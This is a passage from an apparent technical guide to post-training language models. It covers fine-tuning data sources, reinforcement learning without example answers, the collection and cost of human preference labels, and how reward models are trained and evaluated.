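Loss on held-out text is a poor guide to when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues found that it rose while the model's answers improved, so they chose checkpoints by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates, ran benchmarks on the resulting models and tried informal questions on the best candidates. For their reasoning model, they then averaged the weights of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. Results also vary by chance, so it is worth repeating a run if the budget allows. Three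 runs of Tülu 3 70B that differed only in their random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 on the benchmarks. A 70B run took about 50 hours on 64 GPUs, while an 8B run took 6 hours on 32 GPUs.

### Where example answers come from

People wrote the examples for InstructGPT, and they still write them for some public collections. Paid experts wrote the 9,500 examples in No Robots, and volunteers wrote those in OpenAssistant. Zhou and colleagues took most of their examples from question-and-answer sites. They kept highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, except those that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

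Stronger models now write most of the answers in large recipes. The Tülu 3 team kept existing answers by people or leading models and had GPT-4o replace weaker ones. To get varied prompts for particular skills, they drew on about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked GPT-4o to write a problem from each person's point of view. GPT-4o then solved the maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. For OLMo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two open-weight models whose visible reasoning can be copied. Lambert thinks people are still needed for tasks that are new to the models, such as professional work in healthcare and law.

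Maths made up just over a third of the Tülu 3 examples and general chat about an eighth. The team removed parts of the data to see what each contributed to the 8B model. Without the maths data, the score on GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data, the average on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. Removing WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 7.5 per cent. A trainer can therefore look for more data on the skills where the model is weak.

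### Filtering and removing test questions

A model trained on another model's answers can learn to identify itself as that model. Both teams removed answers that mentioned other developers, and the Tülu 3 team added 24 handwritten prompts and answers, each repeated ten times. Ettinger and colleagues also discarded unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and data with unclear licences. They checked answers where they could. For one set of programming problems, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and filtered them with test cases that GPT-4.1 had written. They also cut back on excess simple greetings and on requests their model could not fulfil, such as making images. The Tülu 3 team left out ShareGPT, a popular set of conversations, because the users who shared them had not agreed to their use in training.

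Benchmark questions often turn up in public collections of training prompts. The Tülu 3 team looked for runs of eight tokens that a test question shared with a training prompt, and treated the question as leaked if such runs covered more than half its tokens. When a collection overlapped with more than 2 per cent of a test, they dropped the whole collection, or only the matching examples if losing all of it would noticeably hurt the model. They removed 11.3 per cent of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of maths problems, for overlap with the MATH test.

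The method finds copies that differ only in their numbers, but it can miss a paraphrase. The team also tried matching by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. Cleaning the examples does nothing about test questions the base model saw in pretraining.

### How much the stage has to teach

Zhou and colleagues at Meta argued that supervised fine-tuning has to teach a model very little. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples: 750 from online forums and how-to articles, 200 they wrote themselves and 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

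Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65 per cent of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, and in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests with a 7B model, using up to 16 times as much data did not improve the answers, but filtering the data for quality raised their average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

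LIMA's original training data had no conversations with more than one exchange. Adding 30 of them raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45 to 76 per cent and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are too few to teach much about the world, so the model probably already had most of what it needed. The safety results were weaker. After training on 13 examples of refusals or partial refusals, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

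Lambert replies that the hypothesis gets some intuitions right for the wrong reasons. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model greatly and improve its scores on chat tests, but says this does not always carry over to harder abilities. Base models can also learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on many kinds of reasoning tests, which he finds hard to call superficial. Lambert has described post-training as drawing out abilities the base model already has, but he now expects this to hold only for light post-training recipes.

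The large recipes mostly support Lambert on skills. The Tülu 3 team trained on increasing fractions of their data, and the average score kept rising up to the full set. GSM8K scores rose sharply, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. OLMo 3's reasoning set has about twice as many examples as Tülu 3's set, but Lambert estimates that it has about 20 billion tokens, compared with 300 million for Tülu 3, because each answer includes long reasoning.

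Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B assistant to answer without visible reasoning, starting either from the base model or from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Starting from the fine-tuned model raised the assistant's MATH score from 60.3 to 65.9, but its AlpacaEval score only moved from 27.0 to 27.1. The reasoning examples had improved its maths with little effect on how it chatted.

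Some evidence also supports Zhou and colleagues. When the Tülu 3 team fine-tuned different base models on the same examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B scored 56.4. That gap is much larger than the 8 points they lost by removing all the maths examples. Imitation also has limits. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning their reasoning model on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a strong open-weight model, made it worse.

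For an assistant that mostly chats, a few thousand careful and varied examples are probably enough to begin RLHF. If it must also be good at maths or code, and the base model is not, the evidence favours using hundreds of thousands. Lambert considers about a million prompts enough for an excellent starting point, and thinks returns diminish quickly after that.

### Reinforcement learning without example answers

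In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could start directly from a base model by training DeepSeek-V3-Base with verifiable rewards and no supervised stage. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason at length, but its text was often hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek returned to example answers for R1, the model it meant people to use. According to Lambert, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on filtered samples of R1-Zero's reasoning and later on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general queries. Others have also skipped the supervised stage, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to a trillion parameters.

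Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time at the start, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. At these starting rates, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers earns a reward is about 25 per cent for Qwen2-7B and 4 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B. Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit for near misses can overcome a low starting rate, but a check that only marks answers right or wrong gives no partial credit.

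Success therefore depends heavily on what the base model has already learned, and some reported gains have little to do with the reward. Ettinger and colleagues cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which reports that fixing the prompt template can improve scores more than the reinforcement learning does. They saw a similar effect in OLMo 3, where plain prompts worked much better than a standard chat template because the base model had seen little special formatting. Random rewards have also improved the maths scores of some Qwen models, possibly because training brought out memorized test answers.

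Ettinger and colleagues designed OLMo 3 RL-Zero to rule that out. They removed test questions from the data at every stage and trained the 7B base model on 13,300 maths problems. Its scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose sharply over the first few hundred steps, while random rewards gave no improvement. This is good evidence that the model learned from the reward. But its mid-training had included instructions and worked reasoning, so in effect it had already been through part of the supervised stage. An earlier version with too little reasoning data did not learn to check its work or backtrack.

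Fine-tuning on example answers can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned a base model on general instructions for different numbers of steps before reinforcement learning. Ten steps did little harm, but with more than 20 the final model was clearly worse than one trained without SFT. One possible reason is that imitation makes a model's answers more alike, which gives reinforcement learning less variety to choose from.

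Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, tried to get the benefit of examples without a separate stage. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 medical prompts, using exact answers for half and rubrics for the rest. Their method, OnePO, compares the model's own answers with one from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains on the teacher's answer only if it scores higher than all the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes poor use of such answers. If π is the probability the model gives to a teacher's token and A measures how much better than average the answer scored, the gradients are roughly

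SFT: ∇ log π  reinforcement learning: A × π × ∇ log π

A token with a probability of 0.001 thus gets an update about a thousandth as large as it would in SFT. OnePO cancels this extra factor for unlikely tokens in good answers.

The next table compares the methods on HealthBench (open-ended medical questions), Medbullets (multiple-choice medical questions), IFEval (explicit instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs) and GSM8K. For the medical scores in the last two rows, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2.

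| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 37.7 | 87.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 63.5 | 48.8 | 89.7 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 65.2 | 54.2 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced a capable medical model that was much worse at following instructions. SFT alone scored 55.3 on IFEval, higher than any of the three. OnePO nearly matched it, but only by learning from the teacher's answers, so the model still had examples to imitate even though Chen and colleagues call the method "RL-only". Their larger models, which beat GPT-6 Astra on a professional version of HealthBench, started from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B. Neither has "Base" in its name, and both appear among the models used for comparison, so those results provide little evidence about starting from a raw base model.

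None of this shows that checkable tasks alone are enough to train a good general assistant. An assistant also has to keep track of a conversation, turn down some requests and say correctly what it is, and RL can teach each of these only with a reward that detects it. A few dozen example answers can teach the basics. Yin and colleagues' run on chat prompts showed that a reward model can cover more than an answer check. But they tested only single exchanges, and their base model may well have already seen many questions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues built RL-Zero for research and began both of their general assistants with SFT.

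RLHF gives two more reasons to keep at least a short supervised stage. Human comparisons of two answers provide little information if both answers drift into new questions. The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, which is of little use if the starting model still produces text that reads like a web page.

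## Collecting human preferences

After supervised fine-tuning, the model can answer a question and stop, so people can compare its answers. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, so RLHF relies on comparisons. Before the comparisons begin, a team has to choose the prompts and the labellers and decide what "better" means.

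### The labeller's task

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent collection for which NVIDIA published the labels and the guidelines. A labeller opens a conversation that ends with two possible replies from different models. They first decide whether to skip it, for instance because it contains personal data or asks for medical, legal or financial advice. They then rate each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and explain the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. Finally, they compare the replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or mark neither as valid. They give a reason in a sentence or two. They may use a search engine to check facts, but not a chatbot.

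Guidelines matter most when each reply is better in a different way. NVIDIA's labellers had to put overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and to weigh mistakes by their effect rather than their number. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a reply that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets both right. If two replies seemed equal, labellers had to slightly prefer the shorter one, which counters people's usual preference for long answers.

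Labellers also skipped requests for unsafe content, so a model trained on their labels learns little about when to refuse. Anyone using this dataset needs other data to train refusals.

Other teams gave quite different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, then reversed the priority for the final evaluation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, whose labellers had to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. A trainer who merges NVIDIA's labels with Meta's is therefore mixing measurements of how well a reply meets a written standard with measurements of what one person liked.

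### Prompts and candidate answers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from any one customer. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT. Zhang and colleagues had labellers start with model-written prompts and then continue with their own.

Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers. Someone who wrote the prompt can judge the replies without guessing what it meant, as another labeller would have to, but may favour a reply that agrees with them. Using different people makes live conversation impractical, because the next turn depends on which reply the labeller chose.

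The candidate answers limit what a comparison can reveal. Two samples from one model are often nearly the same, which makes the label mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues measured a related problem with 21 models and 60 everyday prompts. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four sampled answers included at least one that leaned towards traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion or family. When they asked the models to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent.

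Varying the candidate answers made a large difference to training. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose the more traditional answer in each set and trained an 8B Llama assistant on the choices with DPO. The same judge then preferred the trained model to the original 49 per cent of the time when the candidates were ordinary samples, and 81 per cent when they were deliberately varied. More labelling could not have made up for the alternatives missing from the ordinary samples.

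When collecting preferences on conversations, a trainer must also choose which replies to have judged. Wang and colleagues asked for a judgement only on the last reply, after an average of 3.5 earlier turns, while Zhang and colleagues asked for one at every turn, for two to four turns. The earlier turns can affect the verdict, as LMArena (2025) found in votes from its website, where visitors compare two anonymous models. After each vote, the site brings in two new models and includes the winning reply in their context. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, and the drop was smaller when the earlier reply also came from a Gemini model. A trainer who wants to improve a model's behaviour in long conversations should therefore let that model write the earlier replies too.

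### Choices, scales and ties

Labellers can rank several answers at once, which is faster than judging every pair separately. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers gives

K(K − 1) / 2 pairs

so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are worth less than the same number from separate prompts, because they share the same text and one person's view of it.

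Instead of comparing answers, labellers can rate each one on its own. Lambert describes these ratings mainly as useful extra information, since training usually relies on relative judgements. A comparison can also record how strongly a labeller prefers one answer. For its early assistants, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no middle option, so labellers had to favour one answer. Before training its reward model, it reduced each comparison to which answer was better, discarding the strength of the preference.

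Teams treat ties in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to record ties, then dropped them from training. NVIDIA's scale has no tie option for individual labellers, but several labels can average zero. Wang and colleagues kept those pairs in the public data but did not train on them. LMArena's visitors can declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome, whereas Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores "both bad" as a loss.

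It is safest to store exactly what the labeller chose. A preferred answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than its rival, and in a simple comparison a "both bad" vote is the only record of that.

### How often labellers agree

Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements. The contractors they hired agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who did not take the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so there is no sign that screening made labellers more consistent.

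A simple model gives a sense of what 72.6 per cent means. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each labeller independently picks it with probability q. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.726 gives q ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six would be wrong. A majority vote of three such labellers would be right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.93

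These figures are rough, because real pairs vary in difficulty and in some, neither answer is better. They still show what a team gives up by collecting only one label per pair, as Ouyang and colleagues did for most comparisons to save money.

Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three that agreed best. Labels of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3 would become −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2. If the three closest labels still differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair as too subjective or too carelessly judged. They report agreement as a weighted Cohen's κ:

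κ = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which one labeller chose grade i and the other grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if they had chosen independently. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The dataset reaches 0.89, but only after the filter had removed much of the disagreement, so this figure is weak evidence of how often NVIDIA's labellers agreed before filtering.

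Agreement also depends heavily on whether ties are counted. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of conversations about images, found that website visitors and doctoral students agreed 72 per cent of the time when ties were excluded and 56 per cent when they were included. The students agreed with each other only slightly more, at 77 and 59 per cent. Hiring experts may therefore not make labels much more consistent for ordinary requests. Expertise matters more for specialist questions, and NVIDIA required degrees or work experience for its science and programming labelling.

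Labels can also vary with the company that supplies the labellers. NVIDIA's general, science and code labels, which came from Scale AI, cluster around "better", while its multilingual labels, from Translated, cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms trained people to judge more or less boldly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Anyone who trains a model on strength of preference should check for such differences first.

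### Public datasets

Early preference datasets are still used in training mixes. Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, from 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, all in English and with one labeller per prompt. Anthropic collected the comparisons in rounds and used each round's labels to train the model that wrote answers for a later one. Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023, buying more than a million comparisons over 14 stages, but never released them. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (LMSYS, 2023) repeats an outside estimate that they cost about $8 million. OpenAssistant used volunteers and published its data, mostly in English and Spanish, the same year. Wang and colleagues consider both the Anthropic and OpenAssistant sets low in quality by recent standards, because the prompts were simple, the models weak and the checks on labellers limited.

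Four newer collections are more useful today: HelpSteer3, Community Alignment, the votes from LMArena (now called Arena), and the votes from a similar website run by the French government. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French collection.

| Dataset | Size | Labellers | Answers from | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs, with 3 to 5 labels each | More than 6,400 paid people | 17 models | English and 13 others |
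| Arena 140k | 135,634 votes | Anonymous visitors | 53 models | More than 100, just over half English |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices among four answers | 3,603 paid people in five countries | Llama 3.3 70B | Five, 66% not English |
| compar:IA | More than 250,000 votes | Anonymous visitors | 104 models | 89% French |

HelpSteer3 is the smallest but has the most careful labels, and its licence allows commercial use. Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in earlier turns with text from models under more permissive terms. Community Alignment is the best choice for studying disagreement because at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The two websites offer prompts that people really wanted answered.

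An open licence on a dataset doesn't always cover the answers inside it. Termignon and colleagues warn that trainers can analyse compar:IA's answers from closed models and some open-weight models, but can't train on them. They can still take the prompts and generate new answers. Community Alignment's answers come from a Llama model, so Meta's naming rule may apply to an assistant trained on them.

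The public data is also a small and ageing sample. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), from September, still describes the votes from April to July 2025 as Arena's latest release. Arena (2026) had gathered more than 82 million votes by June 2026, so that release is less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data published together with the collection methods. HelpSteer3 is close to a counterexample. NVIDIA released the labels, and Wang and colleagues describe the guidelines, suppliers, entry requirements and filtering rules. They also trained reward models on the data, but it is less clear whether any finished assistant learned only from human labels that are now public. The slides for Lambert's *Lecture 8* instead say "very few", which fits the evidence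 better, and name the HelpSteer series as the best examples. Such data is scarce partly because suppliers' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish it.

### Comparing the model's own answers

Even a good public dataset mostly compares answers that the new model would never write. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the policy's average reward on each prompt x:

Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

The policy's expected score is the sum, over all possible answers y, of the probability π(y) that the policy writes y times the score r(y). A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes barely changes this sum, but a wrong score for a common answer can misdirect the whole training run. Labels are therefore most useful on answers the policy itself produces, which are called on-policy data.

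An old preference pair might contain one reply that answers the question and another that rambles. A model that has been through supervised fine-tuning rarely rambles. Its typical replies might differ in whether they hedge or get to the point, and the old pair contains no information about that difference.

Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely here to mean answers from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest checkpoint. He cites research showing that such data helps, and notes that the early Claude models and Llama 2 relied on repeated rounds of data collection, but adds that the need for it is not well documented. The argument is sound, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

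Companies with popular products can collect preference data cheaply. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. A team that has only the weights can sample as many answers as it likes, but it lacks users' requests and people to judge the replies. If it hires labellers to hold live conversations, it has to keep the current checkpoint running on a server. Labelling suppliers also book their workers weeks ahead. If training falls behind schedule, the labellers start anyway and judge answers from a model that the team no longer plans to use.

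A reasonable compromise is to take real prompts from public collections, sample answers from the team's own fine-tuned model, and spend the labelling budget on those pairs. Older public pairs can still help train a reward model on the basics. Deliberately varied answers, like those in Community Alignment, involve a trade-off, because a model prompted to write four contrasting replies writes differently from one answering normally.

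### What 10,000 pairs cost

Lambert estimates that a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks. The labels arrive in weekly batches. Buyer and supplier settle the instructions in the first weeks, and the buyer usually discards more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. The buyer aims to see the data visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week, and so needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives. New customers may have to wait, since suppliers favour customers with large budgets and well-known names.

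The cost of a smaller collection depends mostly on reading time. In HelpSteer3, the average context has 2,638 characters and the average reply 1,695, so a labeller who reads the context and both replies reads about 1,000 words, which takes just over four minutes at 240 words a minute. Allowing two more minutes to decide and write a sentence brings the total to about six minutes per label. Zhang and colleagues report pay of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The estimate below also assumes that the team discards a fifth of the pairs, so it has to collect 12,500 to keep 10,000, and that the supplier adds 50 per cent to the labellers' pay.

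| Labels per pair | Hours of work | Labellers' pay | Total with supplier's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | $35,000 to $112,500 | $53,000 to $169,000 |
| 3 | 3,750 | $105,000 to $337,500 | $158,000 to $506,000 |

The six minutes, the discard rate and the fee are assumptions. NVIDIA's full procedure would take longer because it includes ratings and long explanations. With one label per pair, each usable pair costs about $5 to $17. The Llama 2 estimate is less than $8 per comparison, in the lower part of that range.

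### Labels from AI models

An AI judge is far cheaper. The same pair is about 1,500 tokens long, and the instructions add perhaps 1,000. Judging 10,000 pairs twice, once in each order to cancel any bias towards the first answer, would take 50 million tokens, or $100 at an assumed price of $2 per million.

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, made this approach popular. GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt, and trainers paired the highest-rated one with a lower-rated one chosen at random. Wang and colleagues object that such labels can be no better than the judge. GPT-4 picked the right answer in 86 per cent of pairs on RewardBench, a test for reward models, and it tended to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Wang and colleagues also note that GPT-4 decided the right answer for some of RewardBench's pairs, so the 86 per cent may overstate its accuracy.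 Current judges are much stronger than GPT-4, though they may still favour their own style.

Later collections such as Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, both from 2024, combine datasets labelled by people with datasets labelled by AI. A reward model trained on the mixture gives one score that reflects both kinds of label. For some pairs, a program chooses the better answer instead of a person or an AI model, using the same kind of check that supplies verifiable rewards.

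People still influence the result when an AI does the judging, because they write its instructions and many of the prompts, and its training included human judgements. But no person has compared the particular pair of responses, so the label is a prediction of what people would prefer. Some researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback to distinguish it from training on human labels. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models available as judges.

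A team that uses an AI judge can check it against people on a small sample. With 400 pairs and agreement of about 75 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.022

so the true rate probably lies within about four percentage points of the measured one. The fair comparison is with how often two people agree on the same pairs, which may be no higher.

Some labels sold as human may come from a chatbot. NVIDIA banned the use of AI tools, and both of its suppliers took steps to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 labellers who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks, and treated suspected use of AI to write explanations as grounds for removal. They don't report how many they removed for that reason.

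Common quality checks are poorly suited to catching labellers who consult a chatbot. A chatbot would easily pass Meta's attention tests, in which only one of four replies was related to the prompt. High agreement doesn't rule out cheating either, because labellers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. Reading the written explanations helps more, especially when several people submit similar wording, but a careful cheat can get past that too.

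### Whose preferences the data records

Only 19 of InstructGPT's labellers answered a demographic survey. Of these, about 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the model also reflects the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. They do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

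Public websites collect votes from more people but record less about them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) grouped Arena's voters by prompt language because the data has no demographic details. The four most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, which does not closely match the world's population. Voting is also optional, and Arena has about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. On compar:IA, science and education account for almost a third of the prompts, probably because schools and universities use the site heavily.

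Recruiting a balanced sample of paid labellers is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried to recruit labellers who resembled the people who use generative AI in each of their five countries. In India, 69 per cent of their labellers were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors needed to read the explanations. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and then selected 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

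They also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, who each chose among four replies to everyday prompts. Three replies expressed different values, and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. Excluding cases in which people chose Llama's answer, the 21 models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's value preferences. Americans chose Llama's answer 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, so many people were evidently content with it, at least on everyday requests.

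The survey found that values varied widely within each country but little between countries. To capture the range of preferences, teams therefore need to recruit varied people within each country, not only from more countries. They also need to keep an anonymous identifier with each label so that they can later see whether a disagreement is random or divides groups.

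## Training and testing the reward model

During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the policy generated about 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored every one. The reward model had to generalize from the labelled pairs, so any errors in its scores directly affected the policy's training.

### From comparisons to a loss

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), and it assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

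P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1.

Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single labels. Maximizing that product is the same as minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms, so each pair with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l contributes

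loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the other a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives the label a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the label's probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

The size of the correction is the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute very little, while labels to which it gave a low probability contribute the most, even though some of those labels are wrong.

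Disagreement between labellers limits how far apart the scores should be. If 84 per cent of people prefer one answer, roughly the rate implied by the agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the difference grows, so the model can become far too confident.

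The scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to both answers in the example gives 6.2 and 5.4, and the difference, the probability and the loss all stay the same. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. The scale does matter, because doubling both scores would raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. The scale also differs between reward models, so a KL penalty that works well with one may be much too weak or too strong with another.

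A single score per answer also can't represent every pattern of preference. If half the labellers strongly prefer a blunt reply and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the best the model can do is give both replies the same score, as it would if the labellers had no preference.

### A language model with one output

In place of the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary, a reward model has a single row of weights w and a constant b:

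r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. The network processes text from left to right, so only this state can depend on the complete answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, w has 4,096 entries. All the other weights come from the language model, and training adjusts them.

The starting checkpoint therefore matters a good deal. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different starting points, data and settings. The table gives the best result for some of the starting points, all with the same preference data. Scores are percentages on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where random guessing would score about 25.

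| Starting checkpoint | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The first four checkpoints all descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. A reward model can be trained from the raw base model, but starting from any of the post-trained versions gave better results on average. The starting model's strengths also carry over. For example, Qwen's models are good at maths, and so are the reward models built on them. Trainers usually build their first reward model from their own SFT model.

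More data helped as well. Malik and colleagues used 270,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 recipe, labelled by GPT-4o, and 80,000 that the company Skywork had selected from existing datasets. The best reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 63.7 when trained on the first set, 64.5 on the second and 73.3 on both.

A larger reward model is usually more accurate, but it takes more compute to run on every answer during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a 6B reward model for every size of InstructGPT, including the 175B policy. It found that training a 175B reward model could be unstable.

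### Batches, epochs and accuracy

OpenAI first split InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers into pairs and shuffled them. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could include up to eight separate updates on the same text.

OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses. For K ranked answers,

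loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over every pair. The network now has to read each answer only once, which means 9 readings for nine answers and not the 72 that 36 separate pairs would need. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

Even so, OpenAI trained for just one epoch, because further passes quickly made the held-out loss worse. One epoch became standard practice, but newer results are less strict. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the effect of extra epochs depended on the learning rate. These are average scores for reward models that started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT and used the Tülu preference data:

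| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

Two epochs at a low learning rate seem worth trying. A third epoch didn't clearly help in any set-up, and at the highest learning rate every additional epoch made the reward model worse.

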